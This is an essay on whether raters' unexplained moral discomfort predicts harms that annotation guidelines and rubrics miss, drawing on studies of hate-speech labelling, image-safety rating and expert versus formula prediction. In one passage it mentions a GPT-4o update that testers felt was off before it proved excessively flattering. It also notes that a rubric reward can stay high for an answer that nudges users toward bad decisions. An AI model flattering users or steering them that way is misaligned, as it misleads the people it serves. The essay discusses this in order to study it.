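# Do human raters' moral intuitions carry information that annotation guidelines remove?

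## Raters, guidelines and what would count as signal

Companies and researchers pay or ask raters, also called annotators, to judge texts, images or the outputs of AI systems, and use the judgments to train or test a system. Most raters work from annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what to look for and how to label it. A rater may find that a chatbot's answer breaks none of the guidelines and still feel that something is wrong with it. That feeling might be an early sign of a problem that nobody has written a rule for. It might also come from tiredness, dislike of the subject, or the kind of prejudice that guidelines are meant to keep out.

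Psychologists call a quick judgment that something is right or wrong, reached without conscious reasoning, a moral intuition. Unexplained discomfort is a narrower term for a rater's sense that something is wrong when the rater can name neither a criterion that the item breaks nor any other reason. It excludes a rater who thinks "this mocks the user's illness, and the form has no box for that," because that rater has a reason and lacks only a label for it.

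### What raters do

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on the quality of ratings and draws on interviews with ten researchers who had done or managed rating work. It uses a common division of rating tasks into three kinds. Labelling means identifying or categorising things, such as the people in a photograph or the species of a plant. Evaluation means scoring an item against set criteria or picking the better of two. Production means writing something new, such as a caption for a video.

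Evaluation has mattered most in training language models. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The rater's choice is an overall judgment, made without scoring separate criteria, so it can reflect anything that influenced the rater, including things the rater could not have put into words.

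Raters in safety testing usually have a more structured task. For *AEGIS2.0* (2025), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA had 12 raters judge conversations between users and language models. At least three raters labeled each conversation as safe, as needing caution, or as belonging to one or more hazard categories such as violence, harassment or self-harm. The researchers then used the labels to train "guard" models, which screen what users type and what a chatbot replies. Social media moderation works similarly. Moderators apply the platform's policy to posts, and the platform can use their decisions to train classifiers that apply the policy to other posts.

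A rubric goes further than a set of categories. It lists separate criteria, each scored on its own and then combined into a total. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics spread from testing language models to training them. The rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, contain more than 48,000 criteria, which 262 physicians helped write.

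To see how a rubric becomes a training reward, take the method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues describe in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). For each training prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, tagging each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then produces 16 answers to the prompt. A judge, which is another language model, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0) for each answer. In the most explicit version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

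$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the judge's mark on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, which is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If an answer meets three essential criteria and misses one optional one, its reward is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91. The reward stays the same if the answer also has a closing paragraph that nudges the user towards a bad decision in a way that no criterion mentions.

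Rubrics do work, so that is not an argument against them in general. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the best version had the judge read the whole rubric and then give a single score from 1 to 10. It beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours a method trained on rubrics, but the same version also gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria applied to every prompt failed. It missed the requirements and common failures of particular prompts, so the quality of the method depends on which criteria a person or model writes down. Researchers have begun to measure the articulability gap, the part of people's shared preferences that a model can learn from examples but that written criteria fail to predict.

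### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking raters the same yes-or-no question. Descriptive annotation asks for their own views, so the result resembles a fine-grained opinion survey. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs labels of this kind. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one view set down in the guidelines, which is what an engineer needs to enforce a platform's policy. Disagreement among the raters then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them, because such datasets neither survey opinion nor apply a rule consistently.

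An experiment contrasting personal judgment with guideline-based labelling randomly assigned 60 UK-based raters to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

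| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures how often raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $P_e$ is the rate expected if raters assigned the same labels in the same proportions but at random. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in this experiment, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. The own-view group's 73.9% agreement was therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

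The control group was asked about "criteria" and given a definition, but its agreement was as low as that of the group asked for personal opinion, so the detail in the full guidelines must account for the jump to 0.78. The posts that divided raters also did not differ systematically between the two low-agreement groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views even when asked not to.

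The researchers chose all 200 posts to encourage disagreement, taking them from a larger collection in which three earlier raters had split two to one. The own-view group would probably have agreed more on an ordinary set of posts, many of them plainly harmless. A bigger limit on learning what the guidelines removed is that the experiment had no outcome to check the labels against. Nobody asked the targets of the posts whether they felt threatened, or followed up what the posters did next. The guidelines clearly produced agreement, but the experiment cannot show whether the variation they suppressed was noise, insight or honest difference of opinion, and it was not designed to.

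### Where a rater's reaction drops out

A rater's reaction can be lost in at least four ways before it reaches the finished dataset. There may be no category that fits it, training may teach the rater to ignore it, other raters may outvote it, or the form may have no place to record it.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a missing category. The sentence "They should lock you up!" is threatening, and the paper calls it clearly problematic, but it isn't hate speech under the paper's definition because it doesn't refer to the target's membership of a group. It would qualify if it included a slur against a group. A rater whose only options are "hate speech" and "not hate speech" must give the original sentence the same label as harmless posts. The definition may be sensible for its purpose, such as enforcing a law against hate speech, but information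 is lost when someone later treats "not hate speech" as "fine". How often a rater's reaction fits an available category also depends on the project. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten schemes for labelling harm that do not translate into one another, from a three-step hate scale to a hierarchy of twelve hazards.

Training influences raters rather than altering their labels. In the Röttger experiment, the full-guidelines group read an instruction to "try to disregard any feelings you might have" about whether they personally found the post hateful. That instruction is right for prescriptive annotation, but a rater who feels uneasy and complies leaves no trace of the unease. Pay can also push raters to set aside their own reactions. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as rater error, rejected the work of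 large numbers of raters and so declined to pay them. Raters paid on those terms have a reason to guess what others will say. These pressures don't always succeed, though. Raters in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) grew frustrated at fitting a nuanced understanding into rigid categories, and they were still finding new difficulties in the definitions weeks after the work began.

Majority voting is applied after raters have given their labels. If an output makes one rater in five uneasy and three randomly drawn raters see it, the chance that at least one flags it is about 49%, but the chance that two or more do, which a majority requires, is about 10%. The vote therefore discards most of the flags on this output, which removes errors if the minority was wrong but loses most of the correct detections if it was right. Röttger and colleagues warn that merging labels in this way can discard minority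 beliefs. Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, instead trains on the proportion of raters who find a text toxic, so a text that three raters in ten find toxic scores 0.3, as Bhandari explains in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Other researchers go further and model each rater separately.

Raters can have reactions that a standard rating form has no place for. In *Just a strange pic*, a Google study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), 637 raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them, using a harm scale, a menu of harm types and an optional comment box. They left 5,372 comments. Raters called some images "just odd" or "uncanny", often because of a distorted face or a misplaced limb, and these images went with a feeling of unease even where nothing was overtly harmful. No harm type covered that unease,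 so without the comment box it would have gone unrecorded. The record is still patchy, since raters commented on only 16.8% of the items they saw and a third of them never commented. The comments also do not show that the odd images would have hurt anyone.

None of these losses is inevitable. The *AEGIS2.0* raters could choose "Other" and describe a hazard in their own words, and Ghosh and colleagues later sorted those descriptions into nine further categories, including manipulation, fraud and unauthorised advice. But this option depends on raters being able to say what is wrong. For those who could not, the closest label was "Needs Caution", which was meant for ambiguous cases, and a rater's inability to explain a reaction is not quite the same as ambiguity in the conversation.

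### Discomfort as a predictor

Guidelines that discard raters' reactions discard information only if those reactions help predict real problems. The useful measure is added predictive value, which is how much knowing the rater's discomfort improves predictions made from the rubric score alone. To test for it, one can compare outputs that have the same rubric score but differ in whether they made the rater uneasy. If real problems are more common among the outputs that made the rater uneasy, discomfort carries information that the rubric lacks. If they are equally common in both groups, discomfort adds no information, however strongly the rater feels it.

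Holding the rubric score fixed matters because a rater's discomfort could track real problems and still add no information beyond the score. A rater who is disturbed by slurs will be uneasy about many harmful posts, but all of those posts may already have failed the rubric.

The test also needs an outcome that depends neither on the guidelines nor on the raters' feelings, such as a confirmed injury or a fault that an independent investigation finds later. Discomfort about items that pass can never be right if "real problem" just means "breaks the guidelines", and it will predict problems almost by definition if the term means "makes other people uneasy". Suitable outcomes are hard to find, and people seldom run this sort of test even on rubrics themselves. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, is a rare example.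 It used an AI judge to score 60 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service on seven criteria, then checked the scores against which customers paid. Drawing out the customer's needs correlated with payment at 0.37 and good pacing at 0.35, but memory for what the customer had said earlier correlated at only 0.02. The plain average of all seven criteria correlated at 0.27, lower than either of the first two alone. The sample is small, the scores came from an AI and a sale is not a harm, so the figures don't show whether raters' discomfort predicts real problems. The same design could still be used to test discomfort, since a sensible-looking criterion may predict nothing, and only checking it against an outcome can reveal that.

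A positive result might look like this invented example. Suppose 10,000 outputs have passed the rubric, and 50 of them have a real problem that it missed. Raters feel discomfort at 20 of those 50 and at 398 of the other 9,950.

| Invented figures | Hidden problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 20 | 398 | 418 |
| No discomfort | 30 | 9,552 | 9,582 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

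Raters feel discomfort at 40% of the problem outputs and 4% of the sound ones. The ratio of those rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 10, so a flag multiplies the odds that an output has a problem by 10. Before a flag, the odds are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. After it, they are 10 to 199, a probability of just under 5%. About 95% of flags are therefore wrong, even though a likelihood ratio of 10 would be a strong signal in most fields.

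About one in 21 flagged outputs has a problem, compared with one in 200 outputs read at random, so the flags carry information even though most of them are false alarms. People who argue about gut feelings tend to focus on only one of these facts. A manager who audits the flags, for example, will see 398 false alarms and conclude that the raters are imagining things. Whether reviewing the flagged outputs is worth the money depends on what a review costs and what a missed problem costs. It would still miss the 30 problems that nobody flagged.

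The share of flags that are right is low mainly because problems are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs hid a problem and the raters stayed the same, they would feel discomfort at 400 of those and at 360 of the 9,000 sound ones, so more than half of their flags would be right. Their discomfort would be worthless as a signal if its likelihood ratio were 1, meaning that they were just as uneasy about sound outputs as about bad ones. We can't tell from the share of correct flags alone whether the signal is weak or the problem is rare.

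### Agreement is not accuracy

Annotation teams rarely know the outcome, so they measure agreement instead. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed admitted that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt they needed it for outsiders to take the data seriously. Agreement is evidence about reliability, the extent to which ratings reflect stable differences between items rather than noise. On the usual scale, a reliability of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in single ratings comes from the items.

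Low reliability does limit what a rating can predict. The correlation between a rating and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. At 0.2 the ceiling is about 0.45, so a single uneasy rater is weak evidence even in the best case. Averaging helps, because independent errors tend to cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, each with reliability $r$:

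$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For ten raters at 0.2, the formula gives 2/2.8, or 0.71, and the ceiling on correlation rises to about 0.85. Kappa for yes-or-no labels is closely related to this kind of reliability, so the formula also gives a rough reading of the Röttger experiment. A single rater in the own-view group was a poor guide to what the other 19 thought, but the share of all 20 who found a post hateful would be quite a steady measurement, with a reliability of around 0.83. A kappa of 0.20 is therefore compatible with a good deal of shared perception, which a team with only two or three raters per item will mistake for noise.

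A steady measurement can still be of the wrong thing. The formula assumes that raters err independently. When they share a prejudice, averaging preserves it, and it raises the calculated reliability. Twenty people who all find a dialect threatening will produce a very stable score. Guidelines can have the same effect, since raters may all misread a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, that is, of having measured the right thing. Every rater who follows Khurana and colleagues' definition will mark "They should lock you up!" as not hate speech. Their kappa will be perfect, but a platform that uses the label to look for threats will miss this one.

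Asking raters to judge the same items again weeks later is a cheap way to distinguish passing moods from stable reactions, though a stable reaction may still be either a settled prejudice or a settled value. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported such a repeat test.

Full guidelines raised agreement among raters from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, and there are three main views of what they remove in the process. The first is that a rater's discomfort is a response to real problems that nobody has named yet, so guidelines remove information along with the disagreement. The second is that guidelines remove mostly error and prejudice, and that what feels like perception to the rater is usually one or the other. The third is that raters disagree because their values differ, so guidelines decide whose view counts, without losing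 a truth or correcting a mistake.

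## The view that discomfort detects unnamed problems

The case for taking a rater's unexplained discomfort seriously rests on five premises:

1. People write criteria from the failures they already know about.
2. Some new failures break none of those criteria.
3. People can respond to features of a text or image that they cannot name.
4. In people with the right experience, those responses track harm.
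5. Guidelines and rating forms leave nowhere to record the responses.

If all five hold, guidelines discard early warnings of the problems that no rule covers. A high rate of false alarms would not refute the argument, because flags for rare problems can be informative even if most of them are wrong.

### Why written criteria run out

People who write criteria usually start from a law, a complaint or an incident, so their list describes what has gone wrong before and can miss something new. In 2025, for example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off before the public found it excessively flattering. They can also write broad rules, such as "do not manipulate the user", that cover cases nobody foresaw. But the rater then has to decide what counts as manipulation, and may have little to go on except an intuition that the answer is pushy.

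In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), which is about marking university work, the education researcher Royce Sadler made the stronger claim that no list of criteria fixed in advance can cover everything that makes a piece of work good or bad. Markers run into two kinds of anomaly. An essay may strike them as brilliant but earn a middling total when they score it criterion by criterion. Or they may notice an important strength or flaw that isn't on the list, and must either ignore it or break the terms they announced to the students. Lengthening the list doesn't help much, because the possible criteria are numerous and overlap, and most stay in the background until a particular essay makes one relevant.

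Sadler's account of marking supports the idea that preset criteria are incomplete. But the markers Sadler describes can often name the missing criterion once they notice it, which a rater with unexplained discomfort cannot do. Sadler also trusts an experienced marker's overall judgment when it conflicts with the total score, but whether raters' judgment deserves the same trust is the question in dispute.

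### Responding without knowing why

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most people can pick out a friend's face from thousands but cannot say how. Polanyi also described an experiment in which researchers showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to show signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Polanyi argued that we attend *from* the details *to* the whole they make up, and so lose sight of the details. In the same way, a rater might get an impression of insincerity from a chatbot's phrasing but be unable to point to the phrases responsible.

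In all of Polanyi's examples, we can check that the person correctly recognized a friend's face or anticipated a shock. The examples show that people can know something without being able to explain it, but they don't establish whether any particular inexplicable feeling is knowledge.

In *Moral intuition* (Woodward and Allman, 2008), the philosopher James Woodward and the neuroscientist John Allman treat moral intuitions as part of a larger set of social intuitions that people learn from experience. Their companion paper, *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008), relies on the Iowa Gambling Task, a laboratory game in which players draw cards from several decks. The bad decks offer some large wins but lose money overall, while the good decks include some losses but make money. Healthy players' skin responses show an aversion to the bad decks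 before they consciously decide to avoid them, and some report a gut feeling. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, lack those responses and keep drawing from the bad decks, in some cases even after realising that they are losing.

Researchers still dispute how unconscious the healthy players' learning is. In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely during the game and found that those who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better. Some hunches that seem inexplicable may therefore rest on reasons people could give if asked the right questions. If that is true of raters, a good follow-up question would help them state part of their discomfort as an ordinary criterion.

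### How a feeling could come to track harm

Allman and Woodward illustrate the learning process with the psychologist Gary Klein's story about two nurses. A novice was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable. The novice had noticed that the baby was lethargic and that her temperature had dropped, though it was still normal. An experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed her mottled skin and rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

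On this account, the nurse learned from many babies. Each time, she saw a set of cues, judged whether the baby was ill, and found out from later tests whether she was right. She could combine the cues without being able to write down the rule. This is a single story, and people retell it because the nurse was right.

Writing the cues down might not replace the intuition. Allman and Woodward argue that conscious reasoning can handle only a little at once, so people who deliberate about a complicated situation concentrate on a few aspects and neglect others, even when they have the information. A rubric with a handful of criteria could fail in the same way. Part of their evidence is a 2006 experiment in which consumers who had been kept from deliberating were happier with their choices, but a large 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage. The nurse's ability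 to combine cues does not depend on that result.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more general theory. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, draws on research that treats emotion as a flexible learning system, which keeps updating a person's sense of what is good or bad in a situation. Many psychologists had instead described moral intuitions as crude, automatic reactions. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, adds that people need no special moral faculty for this learning. They build models of how other people behave and what helps or hurts them, and learn when expectations based on those models fail. Their judgments can therefore depart from their community's norms, and they can even form new moral concepts, as a rater would have to do to notice a kind of harm that nobody had named.

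Two of the premises are in tension, because new failures are the ones that guidelines miss, but learned intuitions are most trustworthy about familiar things. Allman and Woodward give little weight to intuitions about situations so rare or unreal that nobody could have learned from them. Railton's partial answer is that learners can recombine what they know. When rats rest after exploring a maze, their brains replay routes through it, including short cuts they have never taken. People might likewise recognise a harm they have never met if its parts are familiar. The argument is therefore most plausible for failures that the guidelines miss but people know from ordinary life, such as flattery or manipulation. It is much weaker for something like a subtle error in code that no rater has seen cause damage.

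Another weak point is that raters almost never find out what happened to the users, whereas the nurse found out what happened to the babies. Rating projects instead check raters' answers against expected ones. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that collected unsafe AI-generated images, hired 14 professional raters with safety training and made a tenth of their work test items with expected answers. The raters averaged 92% on images and 82% on the text prompts. These scores measure agreement with the organisers, and a rater could improve them for years without learning anything about which images hurt people. Defenders can reply that the relevant experience comes from life, because someone who has been conned may recognise a con. In that case a rater's personal history matters more than time spent rating, and projects seldom record that history.

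Allman and Woodward accept that intuitions sometimes reflect misinformation or bias, and that people cannot tell which ones do by examining the intuitions themselves. They compare an intuition to an alarm bell, which should prompt people to look for features of the situation that would justify it but does not settle anything by itself. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and to Allman and Woodward, argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give a reason to trust it. A developer could provide such a reason by checking raters' past flags against outcomes, without asking raters to explain themselves.

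### The wisdom of repugnance

The boldest version of the view omits the check. In 1997, months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass published an essay against human cloning called *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, but held that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". Kass's examples included incest between father and daughter, eating human flesh, rape and murder. Kass argued that nobody can give a reason equal to the horror of these acts or thinks the horror suspect because of that.

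Rape and murder are poor examples of discomfort detecting unnamed problems, because anyone can say what is wrong with them. The horror feels stronger than the stated reason, but that doesn't mean it carries extra information. Incest and cannibalism are better examples, since people can condemn them even in imagined cases without a victim, but it is hard to establish that the feeling is right in those cases. Kass also gave reasons against cloning, including that it would turn having children into manufacture, and readers can assess those reasons without sharing the revulsion.

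The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied to Kass and other defenders of disgust in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argues that disgust is fundamentally a fear of contamination by reminders of our animal bodies and mortality. People have repeatedly projected it onto groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women, gay people and the lowest castes, whom they described as foul or slimy. Those who felt this disgust could have called it a wisdom too deep for words, as Kass does. Nussbaum trusts anger more, because an angry person claims that someone has done wrong or caused harm, and others can examine that claim.

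Nussbaum's history seriously weakens the claim that repugnance deserves authority. It does less to weaken the claim that repugnance is a reason to investigate before acting, but it does show which reactions to distrust. Disgust at a person or a way of life has a terrible record as a moral guide, and some experiments suggest that people can transfer disgust from an unrelated source to an innocent act. A rater's unease about a chatbot's flattery is a different feeling with a different history, so evidence about gut reactions in general may not apply equally to both.

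### What raters wrote when they had room

Wang and colleagues' study of AI-generated images shows what raters report when a form lets them describe harms it doesn't list. The 1,000 images came from *Adversarial Nibbler*, whose contestants tried to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man and produced what looked like a man covered in blood. Raters gave each image one score for how harmful they found it and another for how harmful they thought others would find it. As reasons, they could select violence, sexual content, stereotypes, or an option for other harms that asked them to explain.

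In the raters' 5,372 comments, fear was the emotion they named most, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of those concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that the raters had marked as not harmful. Sadness had 62 mentions and explicit disgust only 13, while 168 comments expressed confusion. Raters were also often angry, mainly about stereotypes and sexualised pictures, and some found the images funny. The fear about "harmless" images is the most interesting result for the view that discomfort detects unnamed problems. However, these are counts of emotion words, so they may include comments that don't express the emotion, such as one rater's remark that a picture was "not as scary as the prompt sounds".

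Wang and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to identify moral language, based on a theory that sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers fears of physical or spiritual contamination and is closely tied to disgust. GPT-4o found moral language in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts, so raters were bringing in concerns that the prompts did not spell out. Harm ratings were higher where a comment used the language of care, equality or purity (regression coefficients of 0.79, 0.76 and 0.85). Raters also agreed slightly less where comments used the language of care or purity.

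These links cannot show that moral reactions detect harm. The same person wrote the comment and gave the rating, so the figures mostly show that people who find an image harmful explain themselves in moral terms. The study did not check either the comments or the ratings against a later outcome, such as a complaint or an injury. The coding is also unreliable. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on 5,000 Reddit posts that people had labelled, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and 31% of its purity labels were correct. It did better on care, finding 42% of the posts, with 75% of its labels correct.

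Much of what the raters wrote about also had a name already. The prompt words most closely tied to purity comments included "nudity", "naked" and "sexual", and the menu already had a category for sexual content. A rater who objects that a picture makes one group look like terrorists has given a good reason. The closest thing to unexplained discomfort is the unease about odd-looking images, much of which concerned badly drawn faces and bodies. One rater took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", while another saw only a distorted face. The raters were responding to a real defect, but it was in the drawing, and better image generators will largely remove it.

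### Did guidelines make the difference?

Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines shape both which images raters flag and the moral judgments behind the flags. Their study cannot establish this, because all 637 raters had the same instructions. Those instructions told them to "actively refer to your unique values and your personal experiences", which makes this descriptive annotation. The instructions, the comment box and the option for other harms gave these raters unusually good conditions for recording unease.

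*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings from the same 637 people with the earlier verdicts of *Adversarial Nibbler*'s trained professional raters, five of whom had judged each image. The professionals called 24% of the images unsafe by majority vote. They missed many images that the larger group considered harmful, especially those involving bias. Of the 450 images in the bias category, 307 passed both the professionals' review and two automated safety classifiers.

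The way the researchers chose the images produces much of the gap, so the gap does not prove that safety training blinds people. They counted six votes for each image, one from the contestant, who always said "unsafe", and five from the professionals. To get divisive images, they took those with three unsafe votes first and those with two next. Since one of those votes was always the contestant's, at most two came from professionals, and the selection therefore favoured images that most of the professionals had not called unsafe.

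Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic information about the professionals, and say they cannot separate the effect of policy expertise from that of background and experience. Bias was a named category throughout the collection, so the two groups may simply have disagreed about what counts as bias. The standard for a "missed" image was the opinion of the 637 raters. To find out what guidelines remove, researchers would have to randomly assign similar raters to different instructions, as Röttger and colleagues did with hateful posts, and then track what happened afterward.

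### The premises still in doubt

It is easy to accept that people write criteria largely from known failures and that new failures can escape them. Whether raters have nowhere to record a reaction depends on the form, and a developer can easily add a comment box or a button marked "something is wrong and I can't say what". Researchers have yet to show that raters respond to harmful features of AI outputs before they can name them, or that those responses track harm among outputs that pass the rubric. The second point matters more, because a feeling can be sincere, stable and impossible to explain and still be a prejudice.

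## The view that guidelines remove error and prejudice

People who favour strict guidelines argue that even careful raters can't tell by introspection which of their feelings to trust, because a sense of wrongness feels much the same whether it comes from a real danger, a bad night's sleep or an unfamiliar accent. Guideline writers make that distinction in advance, when they have time to think and can argue with each other about what matters. They will miss some unusual cases, but on this view raters who followed their feelings would miss more. Those raters would also condemn many harmless items, too often ones by people who talk or live differently from them.

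### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology and criminal justice. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' unaided forecasts with forecasts from simple formulas that used the same information. The formulas were seldom worse and often better.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest case Meehl found, a study of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age, type of offence and work history, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the point count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When forecasting that a man would keep to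 his parole, the count was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. When forecasting a violation, the count was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the count gave a forecast for everybody. It is striking that simply adding up points did at least as well as the better psychiatrist on each question, even though the margin was tiny.

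A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled the results of 48 such comparisons. Statistical formulas did better in 52% of them, about equally well in 38% and worse in 10%. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, William Grove and colleagues counted differences of less than about five percentage points as ties. Formulas did better in 46%, tied in 48% and did worse in fewer than 6%.

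Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of how well people predict reoffending and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then pooled only studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment, 31 in all, with 45,673 judgments. The tools still predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, so the finding doesn't depend on the weak studies.

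Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from the way researchers score the contest. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of people with the same recorded facts go on to reoffend, and that a forecaster gives each of them a probability $p$ of doing so. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Its average for this group is:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

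Nobody can avoid the $q(1-q)$ part without knowing more about the individuals. The $(p-q)^2$ part is zero only when the forecast equals the group's actual rate, which a good formula estimates from past cases. An expert who has only the recorded facts can therefore match an ideal formula but can't beat it.

An expert who has an extra fact can predict better than a formula. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula gives a 90% chance for this Friday too, but an expert who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg will put the chance near zero. People who trust raters' discomfort similarly think the rater has noticed something decisive that the rubric leaves out.

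It is hard to tell a real exception, such as a broken leg, from a false one. If Glotz's leg is broken, the formula's forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81 and the expert's forecast of 0 has none. If he only has a sore finger and is as likely to go as ever, the average squared error is 0.9 for a forecast of 0 and 0.09 for the formula's forecast. Overruling the formula with a forecast of 0 therefore reduces the error by 0.81 for each real exception and increases it by 0.81 on average for each false one, so it improves accuracy only if more than half of the exceptions are real.

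Few raters would meet that standard for rare problems. In the invented example of 10,000 outputs, fewer than 5% of the raters' flags were right, so overruling the rubric at every flag would make the results much worse. Sending the flagged outputs to a reviewer could still be worthwhile.

When experts insist that "this one is different", Meehl proposed counting how often they are right when they feel that way, and ignoring the feeling if their record is worse than the formula's. This is close to the test of added predictive value. Meehl also separated the information used in a forecast from the method of combining it. An expert may be needed to observe a patient's expression and write it down, even if a formula should then be used to weight it. A developer could treat raters' discomfort the same way, by recording it as a tick and using past outcomes to calculate its weight. Meehl's findings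 are evidence against letting raters overrule the formula, but not against collecting their reactions.

### Variation that nobody wants

When several people judge the same case, the avoidable part of the penalty splits in two. Writing $\bar p$ for their average forecast,

$$\text{average of } (p-q)^2 = (\bar p - q)^2 + \text{variance of } p$$

The first term is bias, the error the judges share, and the second is noise, the scatter of their judgments around their average. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, and argue that organisations badly underestimate it. Summarising the book, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. At an insurance company, underwriters' premiums varied five times as much as executives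 expected.

Sibony and Sunstein trace noise to three sources, all easy to find among raters. Some raters are stricter than others overall (level noise). The same rater is stricter when tired or in a bad mood (occasion noise). Raters also rank items differently, because one is more bothered by cruelty to animals and another by bad medical advice (pattern noise). Nobody defends occasion noise, since a rater's mood or tiredness doesn't change how harmful a chatbot's answer is. Pattern noise is often the largest of the three, and it is harder to condemn because it comes from people's values, tastes and experience. If a rater spots manipulative phrasing because a relative once lost their savings to a con, that skill will appear in the statistics as pattern noise.

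The argument from noise therefore works only where raters ought to give identical judgments. Expecting this is reasonable when they apply a platform's policy, but much less obviously so when they judge whether a joke is cruel.

Guidelines are also only one way to reduce noise. Sibony and Sunstein recommend breaking a judgment into four or five separate assessments, much as a rubric does, though structured interviews of the kind Kahneman favoured end with an intuitive score. They also recommend averaging independent judgments, which reduces noise without telling anybody to ignore their feelings. In the Röttger experiment, the 20 raters who gave their own views agreed poorly with one another, but their average was fairly steady. A developer worried only about noise could hire more raters instead of writing stricter rules, though this would cost more. Averaging does not remove prejudice that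 raters share, so shared prejudice is a better reason for guidelines than noise is.

### Prejudice against a dialect

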